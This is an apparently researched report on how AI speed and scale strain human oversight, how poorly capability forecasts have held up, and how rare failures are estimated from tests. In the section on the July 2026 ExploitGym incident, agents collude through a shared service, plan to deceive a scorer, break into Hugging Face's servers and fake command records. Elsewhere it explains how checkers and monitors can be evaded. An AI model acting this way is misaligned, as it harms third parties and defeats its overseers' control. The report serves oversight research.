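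Testers measure the speed of present systems directly, so nobody has to infer it from their transistors. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* gives output speeds in tokens per second, where a token is the piece of text a model produces at each step. Two services that run large models on Cerebras chips are much faster than usual. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertises up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, as much as 14 times its standard speed. VentureBeat (2026) reports a measured speed of 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights. The table converts these speeds into words, at three-quarters of a word per token, and compares them with a person who reads 250 words a minute.

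| Model or service | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (highest setting) | 67 | 3,000 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high setting) | 89 | 4,000 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (highest setting) | 94 | 4,200 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (highest setting) | 235 | 10,600 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 33,800 | 135 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 44,100 | 177 |
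| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,100 | 285 |

These multiples are far below 10,000, let alone ten million. They don't really compare thinking speeds, because people don't think by reading, and a model may use hundreds of tokens on something a person sees at a glance. They also don't show how fast future systems will be, because a change of hardware can make the same model many times faster.

A model that generates text quickly does not always finish tasks quickly. In late November, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Haiku 5.5 needed 14.7 minutes per task and Claude Opus 5.5 needed 25.2, both at their highest settings. Haiku therefore finished tasks 1.7 times as fast as Opus, although earlier in the month it had generated text 2.5 times as fast. Opus took more than five minutes to produce the first word of an answer, while the much simpler Celeris-1 took 0.7 seconds. The most capable models are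 slow to react when thinking hard, but an agent can get around this by writing a small program that reacts for it.

### The pace of everything else

Even a system that thought ten million times faster than people would still have to wait for other things. Suppose one of the research agent's assignments would take a person ten days, nine spent thinking and one waiting for experiments to run. If the agent thinks 100 times as fast, the assignment takes 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 days, which is about nine times faster overall. If it thinks ten million times as fast, the assignment still takes a day. In general, when a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

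1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Machinery and people both slow AI systems down. Moving the same drone 100 times faster takes about 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, and its motors could not deliver that. An AI system also has to wait for people as long as it needs them to sign a contract, approve a payment or pour concrete. Critics of Critch's argument conclude that his ratio greatly exaggerates how much faster an AI could act in the world.

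They are right about the ratio, but the delays may protect people less than they suggest. Copies of a system could hold thousands of conversations at once, so one slow person need not hold up the rest of its plans. Companies also gain by removing slow steps, including steps done by people. Some work, such as writing software, trading shares and breaking into computers, has hardly any physical part to slow it down, and Critch's argument is much stronger for that work than for building factories.

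AI research lies in between. OpenAI's staff often used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. The company reports that the faster service now lets them repeat this cycle several times in a working day. It says that when engineers use the service to deal with system failures, people still make the judgements and deploy the fixes. Someone who has to make four decisions a day instead of one has a quarter of the time for each.

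### More text than anyone can read

Large numbers of agents create a problem even if each one is fairly slow. Take 1,200 agents, about as many as METR linked to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and suppose that each writes 100 tokens a second without a pause. Together they write

1,200 × 100 × 0.75 = 90,000 words a second,

or 5.4 million words a minute. Reading all of it as it appears would take 21,600 people at 250 words a minute. With three eight-hour shifts a day, the company would need 64,800 readers, even if none of them ever took a day off.

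Real agents write less than this, because they spend part of their time waiting for commands to finish. If they wrote for only half the time, 10,800 people could keep up. Much of the text would also be routine, so the company might have people read a random 1% of it, which would take 216 readers even if the agents wrote constantly. That is enough to notice a common fault. If the agents make the same false report 300 times, the sample has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one. But if a single message contains the plan for a break-in, the readers have a 99% chance of missing it. Sampling therefore works much better for predicting rates than for enforcing a bound.

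### Crashes too short for people to stop

Stock markets offer the best-documented precedent for machines acting faster than people can respond. On 6 May 2010, human and automated traders produced the Flash Crash, a market-wide fall that took five minutes. That is enough time for a person to press a button, but hardly enough to find out what has gone wrong.

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) searched stock prices recorded to the millisecond between 2006 and 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. It counted a crash when a stock's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up, and fell by more than 0.8%, within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. It found 18,520 crashes and spikes, at least a dozen per trading day on average. Some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

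Shorter events were much more common, with about ten times as many lasting between 100 and 200 milliseconds as between 900 and 1,000. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size divides the number of events by a fixed factor. This pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter events, starting at about 950 milliseconds for spikes and 650 for crashes. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities nobody can notice a signal and act on it in less than about a second. Johnson and colleagues conclude that people help to set prices on the longer timescale and that machines alone set them on the shorter one.

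They attribute the crashes to many traders using the same strategy. In their model, *N* traders watch the last *m* movements of the price, which allows 2^(*m*+1) strategies. A program that has to act within milliseconds must be simple, so it uses few past movements and *m* is small. With *m* = 3 there are only 16 strategies, so 1,000 traders would average more than 60 per strategy. Many of them then sell at the same moment without planning to. A hundredfold increase in the number of traders makes price swings about 100 times larger when there are few strategies, but only about ten times larger when there are many.

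The link to human reaction times is an inference, since the price records do not identify who made each trade. Johnson and colleagues accept that other explanations might fit, and that their model omits details that could matter. They found that the ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and suggest a connection with the financial crisis of those years. This connection is much more speculative, because a troubled bank's shares might behave oddly for many reasons.

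The study shows that abrupt price movements can begin and end before anyone can step in. The crashes in its model happen because the traders are simple and alike, so it provides little evidence about intelligent agents. More intelligent agents might use a wider range of strategies, so fewer of them would crowd into the same one. But a thousand copies of one AI model have the same weights and may well respond to the same news in the same way.

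Fast events can still be predictable. In Johnson and colleagues' model, so many traders favour the same action just before a large movement that the price is briefly close to deterministic. A fast enough machine could predict the crash and act against it. In the model, adding traders with random strategies shrinks the swing by up to 29%, and adding traders who oppose the popular strategies shrinks it to about a tenth of its size. Johnson and colleagues left remedies for particular kinds of crash to later work.

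### Months of work in a day or two

In 2026 AI systems also quickly completed research that had taken people months or years. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains where the "seed" numbers came from in the US standard for a widely used method of signing data digitally. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied these numbers without explanation for the standard, which was adopted in 2000. The most popular story was that an NSA employee had made them from a joke phrase, perhaps "Bob and Jerry rule". An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal Claude model without mentioning that story, and according to Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026), the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator that started from the time on a computer's clock in 1997 and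 1998.

That half-hour doesn't measure how much faster the model thinks, because the human searchers included amateurs and the joke phrase had sent them in the wrong direction. For safety, it matters more that the answer was hard to find but easy to check. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes writing a new version of the generator to confirm that it produces the published seeds. The method yields about twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, which is still unexplained, but people can accept the main result without trusting the model or following its reasoning.

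Other results take more checking. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* adds that the model halved the method's effective key strength in 60 hours, using a flaw that years of expert review had missed. The model did most of the research, but according to The Hacker News (2026), people directed the work, provided computing resources and extensively verified the results.

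In biology, waiting for a laboratory may take longer than the design work. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many modern drugs do, and protein engineers have historically needed months to design one from scratch. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a 48-hour session in which Claude models designed binders using up to 12,500 hours of processor time, equivalent to about 260 processors running throughout. The models also screened their designs by computer to predict which ones would bind, but someone still has to make the proteins and test them.

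In September, Anthropic described about 950 Claude agents searching DNA databases for 21 hours, or about 20,000 agent-hours. This is mainly an example of total output. If each agent did as much in an hour as a person does, a supervisor who started reading the agents' records the next morning would have about ten years of one person's full-time work to review.

### Acting before the check is finished

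Speed undermines verification most when a system keeps running after it changes. Gumbau Mezquita calls the time between the change and the result of the check an uncertified window. If a check takes time *τ* and the new version starts work at once, it acts unchecked for at least *τ*. The article derives this delay from the theoretical difficulty of verification, but it follows simply from the fact that every check takes some time.

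The number of unchecked actions grows with the speed and number of agents. If a check takes *τ* seconds, *n* copies that each take *r* actions a second will take *n* × *r* × *τ* actions before it finishes. A research agent that runs a command every two seconds will run 1,800 commands during an hour-long check, and 1,200 such agents will run 2.16 million.

If an AI system changes faster than a checker can verify it, the checker falls further behind over time. Suppose an agent revises its own code every ten minutes, and a checker needs an hour for each version. After eight hours the agent has produced 48 versions, and the checker has finished seven. Six checkers working in parallel could keep up, but they would finish checking each version 50 minutes after the agent had replaced it.

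It can also be unclear what counts as a change. The research agent's weights may stay the same for months while changes in its context alter its behaviour. A company that repeats its checks only when it installs new weights will miss these changes.

### Waiting, slowing down and keeping records

The simplest remedy is to stop the system after every change until the company has checked it, but the system does no work during the check. If the approved version keeps working while the company checks its successor, the company loses only the benefit of the improvement during that time. Anthropic has accepted such a delay in planning to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

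Waiting for approval before individual actions can slow the work much more. If the research agent proposes a command every two seconds and a manager takes 30 seconds to approve each one, the work takes 16 times as long. If the manager approves only the 1% of commands that are irreversible, the average delay is 0.3 seconds and the work takes 15% longer. This depends on identifying those commands correctly, and one that looks harmless may be irreversible. During a system failure or an attack, damage may also mount while the agent waits for permission to stop it.

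Waiting for a check to finish also doesn't prevent it from giving the wrong answer. Gumbau Mezquita considers a company that certifies each version with 99.9% confidence before allowing the next change. Suppose each approved version therefore has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 approved versions are all safe is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A system that changes once a week takes 19 years to go through 1,000 versions, while one that changes every ten minutes takes about a week. An error rate that seems tolerable for ordinary software may therefore be far too high for a system that rewrites itself quickly.

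Slowing a system down gives people more time, but the limit has to restrict how much they must review. The company might let the research agent think at full speed but make only one change to the shared code each hour. It would also need to limit the size of each change, because the agent could otherwise put a day's work into a single change that nobody could review in an hour. Running fewer copies of the agent would reduce the amount of text to read without slowing any of them down.

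Customers and competitors push companies to make their systems faster. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that costs twice as much for up to 2.5 times the speed. Johnson and colleagues describe a new transatlantic cable meant to save traders five milliseconds. A company that slows its own systems may lose business to one that doesn't, so speed limits are probably easier to keep when an exchange or a government imposes them on everyone.

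People can examine records afterwards at their own pace, as Johnson and colleagues did with the stock prices, analysing events that had lasted a few milliseconds. But their records did not identify the traders, and they would have needed that information to choose between explanations. The company has to decide in advance what to log, and store the logs where the agent cannot edit them. Even with perfect records, reviewing them afterwards is only soon enough if the harm can be reversed. The company could restore deleted data from a backup, but could not recall data that the agent had already sent to a stranger.

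### Checkers that keep up

An automated checker can examine every action as fast as the agents act, but people may still have to deal with its alarms. If 1,200 agents each run a command every two seconds, the checker examines 600 commands a second. If it wrongly stops one harmless command in 1,000, it raises 51,840 false alarms a day, and at a minute per review the company needs 108 people on eight-hour shifts. That is far fewer than the 64,800 who would have to read everything, but it is still enough work to tempt a company to make the checker less sensitive, which usually means missing more real harm.

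People must then trust the checker about everything it lets through. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if a checker tests only a limited set of inputs, fixed in advance, and approves any system that behaves correctly on them, some changing system can pass every check while always being unsafe. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on the inputs the checker tests and badly on the others. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the proof does not show that real systems do this. The company could defeat this construction by choosing the test inputs at random after the agent had settled on its new version, but random tests might still miss a fault that appears on very few inputs.

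A second language model can detect many kinds of harm, including some that nobody listed beforehand. But it may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both are copies of the same model, and its reasoning would add to the text that people cannot read in time. If the company uses a third model to monitor the second, the third needs a monitor too, and so on. A short, fixed filter on the agent's commands avoids this regress and can run as fast as the agent, but it detects far fewer kinds of harm.

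## Forecasting what a system can do and how far its effects spread

A company choosing which of its agent's commands to filter needs to know what the agent can do. Before training, the company has only earlier models and a plan for the new one. From these it can accurately forecast the new model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text, but it can't tell from the loss which abilities the model will have.

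### What scaling laws leave out

The number is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text by averaging the Shannon surprise of each token that actually comes next. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more weights, data and computing power. Researchers call a formula for this fall a scaling law. A simple one for a model with *N* weights is

*L*(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α,

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. If α were −0.1, each doubling of the number of weights would cut the loss by about 7%. Curves for loss have held across more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

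Because loss is an average over all kinds of text, it can barely change even when one ability improves a lot. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to nearly 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), but the average loss falls by only 0.000033 bits. A company could therefore forecast the average loss almost perfectly and still not know whether its next model would be able to add.

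*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) says that the classical scaling laws don't predict the score a model will get on a particular task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also criticises averaging, and adds that as models grow, scores on some tasks rise steadily, while others level off or get worse.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models improved only at about 10²³, so a forecast for LaMDA based on GPT-3's threshold would have been too low by about a factor of five.

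In another example, experts misjudged a failure. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without such a redesign, after training with about eight times as much computation as the largest GPT-3.

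Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the way researchers score answers produces most of these jumps. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score for whole answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a 3% chance of getting each question right will score zero on a 20-question test more than half the time.

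Experiments with GPT-3 models supported this. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement became smooth, and with more test questions even the small models beat chance. They also found that over 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, relied on one of two measures that give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

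This explains why scores jump, but the jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. If one of the research agent's assignments takes 40 steps and a single mistake ruins it, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% increases the chance of finishing from 13% to 67%. A company that counted only finished assignments would be surprised by this increase, but might have predicted it by measuring single steps. The calculation is rough because mistakes are not independent and an agent can sometimes correct its own.

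Scoring doesn't explain every jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two sets of exam-style questions, using measures that give partial credit. Performance still began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. Because loss is predictable, a forecaster who knows that level can predict when performance will start to improve, but finding the level requires a model that has already passed it.

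Chance also affects which abilities a model gains. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many small models of each size on tasks such as addition, varying only the random numbers used in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle longer sums than those in training and one that mostly could not. If only one model is trained at each size, ability can therefore appear to jump when one of them lands in the better group. Developers usually train only one model at the largest size, so even a perfect forecast might give them only the probability that it will have the ability.

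### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The trend also depended on experimental details. Scores on a common-sense quiz followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments but rose and fell in another's, even where both had trained on the same collection of text. The groups' models had different designs, and one group offered fewer answer choices.

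Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that multiple-choice tests are part of why capabilities are hard to predict from scale. A model picks the answer it finds most probable. If it gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each of three wrong answers 20%, it answers correctly. If a larger model gives the right answer 45% but one wrong answer 50%, it answers incorrectly, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

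Forecasts do much better when the training method stays the same. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the formula

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α,

where *Q* is accuracy, *C* is training computation, and *A* and α are positive numbers estimated separately for each test. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error over 12 tests was 2 percentage points, although it reached 5.6 points on mathematical word problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* achieved an average error of 1.99 points over 66 tasks by training a neural network to extend the curves.

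Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that scored at least five points above random guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method therefore forecasts how an ability grows once it has appeared, but gives little warning of an ability that no smaller model has, the case that worries safety researchers most.

Outside a controlled experiment, training methods change. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models from many developers to estimate, for each amount of pretraining computation, the score that 98% of models would fall below. They then checked whether this limit held for models released in the following months. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept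 exceeding it. Zhang and colleagues also found that training after the pretraining stage most improves reasoning and instruction-following, and does little to raise scores on tests of knowledge. Pretraining computation therefore predicts a model's knowledge better than its reasoning ability.

Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives about 168 for November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, and six days later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Both models were about five months ahead of the trend.

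That is a fairly small error, but the test was easy because Epoch AI had estimated the trend only two months earlier. Models without the new kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A forecaster who applied that rate to the best score of September 2024, about 137, would have expected only 150 by November 2026. The new trend was useful once it had begun, but a forecaster in 2024 needed to know that a new training method was about to change the rate of improvement.

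A forecast of average ability can miss large differences in how much work AI systems can complete. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The two models are five points apart on Epoch AI's index, or about four months of ordinary progress, yet Fable 5.2 completes nearly twice as many projects to the required standard. A freelance project needs many things to go right, so a small gain on each may produce a large gain overall, as in the 40-step assignment.

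Specialised abilities can also improve faster than the general trend. Anthropic considered the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started a programme of more than $100 million to secure important software. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), reviewing the public evidence for Epoch AI, estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at turning known flaws into working attacks. They could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws, because spending on the search had surged too. Epoch AI reports that sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of hacking tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model directly, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, in a field that was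 already advancing fast.

Forecasts have worked best for averages over many tests, over short periods, and for abilities smaller models already show. They have worked badly for the effects of new training methods and for whole tasks on which current models score near zero. Dangerous abilities often involve such tasks, because developers want a warning before any model has the ability. These forecasts also don't cover what a model will choose to do with its abilities.

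### Why reach exceeds measured ability

How far a system's effects spread depends on its access and the other systems it works with, as well as its own abilities. Even a perfect forecast of its test scores could therefore understate how far they spread.

Test scores may understate what a model can do, because they reflect only the methods the testers used. Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Testers would have underrated these large models if they didn't know about the method or had dismissed it after trying it on small ones. People can discover such methods after a model's release, so its useful ability can rise without any change to its weights.

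Tools and access further extend what a system can do. The research agent may be unable to crack a password but could still use one that someone has left in a file it can read. A system can also act through people. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (2026) reports that AI models created fake identities and tried to persuade people to approve malicious code. A test on an isolated machine can measure how persuasive such messages are, but not how many people will receive them or what those people can approve.

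### Teams that behave unlike their members

A company that has tested one agent carefully may want to run nine copies as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined whether the team would behave as the single agent does. They gave the same programming tasks to one agent and to a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each model in each arrangement about 30 times.

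In one task the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal required treating at least 27. The average cost would then be at least

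(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

No program could meet both goals, so the results showed which goal the agents favoured. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points and 1 point for the two less capable models.

The problem did not grow with ability in a second task, where the agents had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many readers and contain little misinformation. Again, they could not fully achieve both goals, and teams did worse on safety than single agents with every model. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from the same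 team's results on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another Claude model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank by 84%, to about 4 points.

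This is good evidence for the sepsis task, with some reservations. The model that read the records had access to the final result of each run, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The experiments covered only Claude models.

The individual coders behaved reasonably. Developers generally want agents to follow instructions, including instructions to stay within an assigned part of the program. The harm appears only when the parts run together, so testing each coder separately would not reveal it.

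Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document stating the safety requirements and to give one coder authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the program. On the news task, this brought teams to within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

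Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of agents write consulting proposals for ten imaginary clients, some of whom made unethical requests. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but the gap was smaller for most of the newer models.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents did instead (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

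ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared service for installing software, and on the evening of 8 July one agent began leaving messages there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had joined and posted over 70,000 messages and files.

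The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they started large joint projects to deceive it. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group.

On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, exposed on the internet. The next day agents broke into the platform's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI had never put in place the check they were trying to defeat.

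OpenAI expected that the agents would not communicate. This bound on their behaviour failed because it depended on the shared service keeping its users apart, which the service did not do. Forecasting each agent's ability more accurately would not have exposed that problem. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, though they had no experiment to confirm this. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to deceive the scorer.

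The incident also shows why the findings of one study of agent teams can't be assumed to hold for all teams. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents did too little because each kept to its own part of the work, but the ExploitGym agents went far beyond their assignments to help one another. One researcher noted that the ExploitGym agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain their behaviour, but the investigators did not examine that possibility.

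Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, started work already knowing that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. She wrote afterwards that she had still been wrong about five things:

- She assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had started several helpers. In fact about 1,200 separate agents had found one another.
- She thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" might be a garbled account of something ordinary. The agents had used several message boards, as well as at least two places on the open internet.
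- She believed they had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. They could already produce the answers and wanted information about the scorer.
- The agents' willingness to make sacrifices for the group surprised her. Some volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early.
- She had not seen agents make sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour before. In about 7% of the records the team examined, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. The cases that the team found were small tests, and the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

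Someone who studies AI risk professionally made these mistakes about an event that had already happened. A forecaster working months earlier would have known even less about the scale, the methods and the motives. All five mistakes made the incident seem smaller or more ordinary than it was.

The blogger thezvi (2026) was less surprised. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, he called the incident "exactly what has been predicted", and on more levels at once than even he had considered. The argument from instrumental goals partly supports him, since it implies that agents will seek information, access and allies, but it doesn't let us forecast which system will do so, or when. He also remarks that readers would have dismissed the story as too neat if it had been published as fiction, which suggests that people can expect a kind of event and still find an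 accurate description of it implausible.

In August 2026, Cotra made a more specific forecast, that leading agents would probably be able within six months to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. This will be hard to score, because agents could have the ability without using it, or use it without anyone noticing.

The investigators' limited access restricts what can be learned from their account. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI later lost control of some of its own infrastructure, but this fell outside those dates. The investigators could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They also disclose that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of their wording choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

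The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Other copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. The reading agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators saw no sign that their reading agents were deliberately deceiving them, but could not rule it out. To test how complete their records were, they traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

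The investigators' agreed scope excluded some of the questions that matter most for forecasting: how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had records only from agents that had taken part in the incident, so they could not tell how many others had the same opportunity and ignored it.

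## Estimating rare failures from tests

To estimate how often an agent misbehaves, you need to know how many chances it had to do so. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident didn't have that number, but testers do, because they decide how many cases to run. Suppose the company gives its research agent 1,000 trial assignments, and the agent never reports a failed experiment as a success. The true rate of false reports may still be above zero, and the company wants to know how high.

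### The rule of three

If the agent makes a false report with probability *p* on each assignment, and the assignments are independent, the chance of no false report in *n* assignments is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *n* = 1,000 and a rate of 1%, this chance is about 0.00004, so a clean record is strong evidence against a rate that high. For a rate of 0.1% it is 37%, so a clean record would be unremarkable. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

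(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 1,000 assignments without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. Zero complications in 100 patients is compatible with a risk of 3%.

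The 95% measures how reliable the testing procedure is, rather than the probability that a particular agent's failure rate is below the limit. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, about 5% of tests with 1,000 trials would still find no failures. A company that tests 20 versions with exactly this rate has a 64% chance of at least one passing (1 − 0.95²⁰). It therefore can't keep adjusting its agent and repeating the test until the agent passes, then claim 95% confidence. Nor can it dismiss a single failure as bad luck, because one failure in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

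Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. At that rate, 1.2 billion uses would still produce about 1,200 failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day, so those failures could all happen within a day.

Running three million tests is practical for a chatbot. If each test takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies working in parallel can finish in under nine hours. The research agent would need about 25 years to complete three million assignments with the same number of copies, if each assignment takes three days.

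### Which assumptions fail for a capable agent

The rule assumes that the test cases are independent and drawn from real use, and that testers recognise every failure. All three assumptions may roughly hold for a chatbot that answers short questions, but they are doubtful for the research agent.

Testers who need three million cases will probably write a few thousand and have a language model reword them. If the agent passes or fails each group of 1,000 rewordings as a whole, the three million tests count as only 3,000 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Copies of an agent can also influence one another during use, as they did on the ExploitGym message board, so testing each copy alone may not reveal what they do together.

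The second assumption fails under distribution shift. Suppose the agent finds working passwords in 1% of real assignments but in none of the tests, and misuses them one time in 1,000. Its real failure rate is one in 100,000, ten times the limit that three million tests without a failure seemed to establish. The company can't easily prevent this shift, because people give a more capable agent new kinds of work, and the agent partly chooses its own situations when it decides which files to open.

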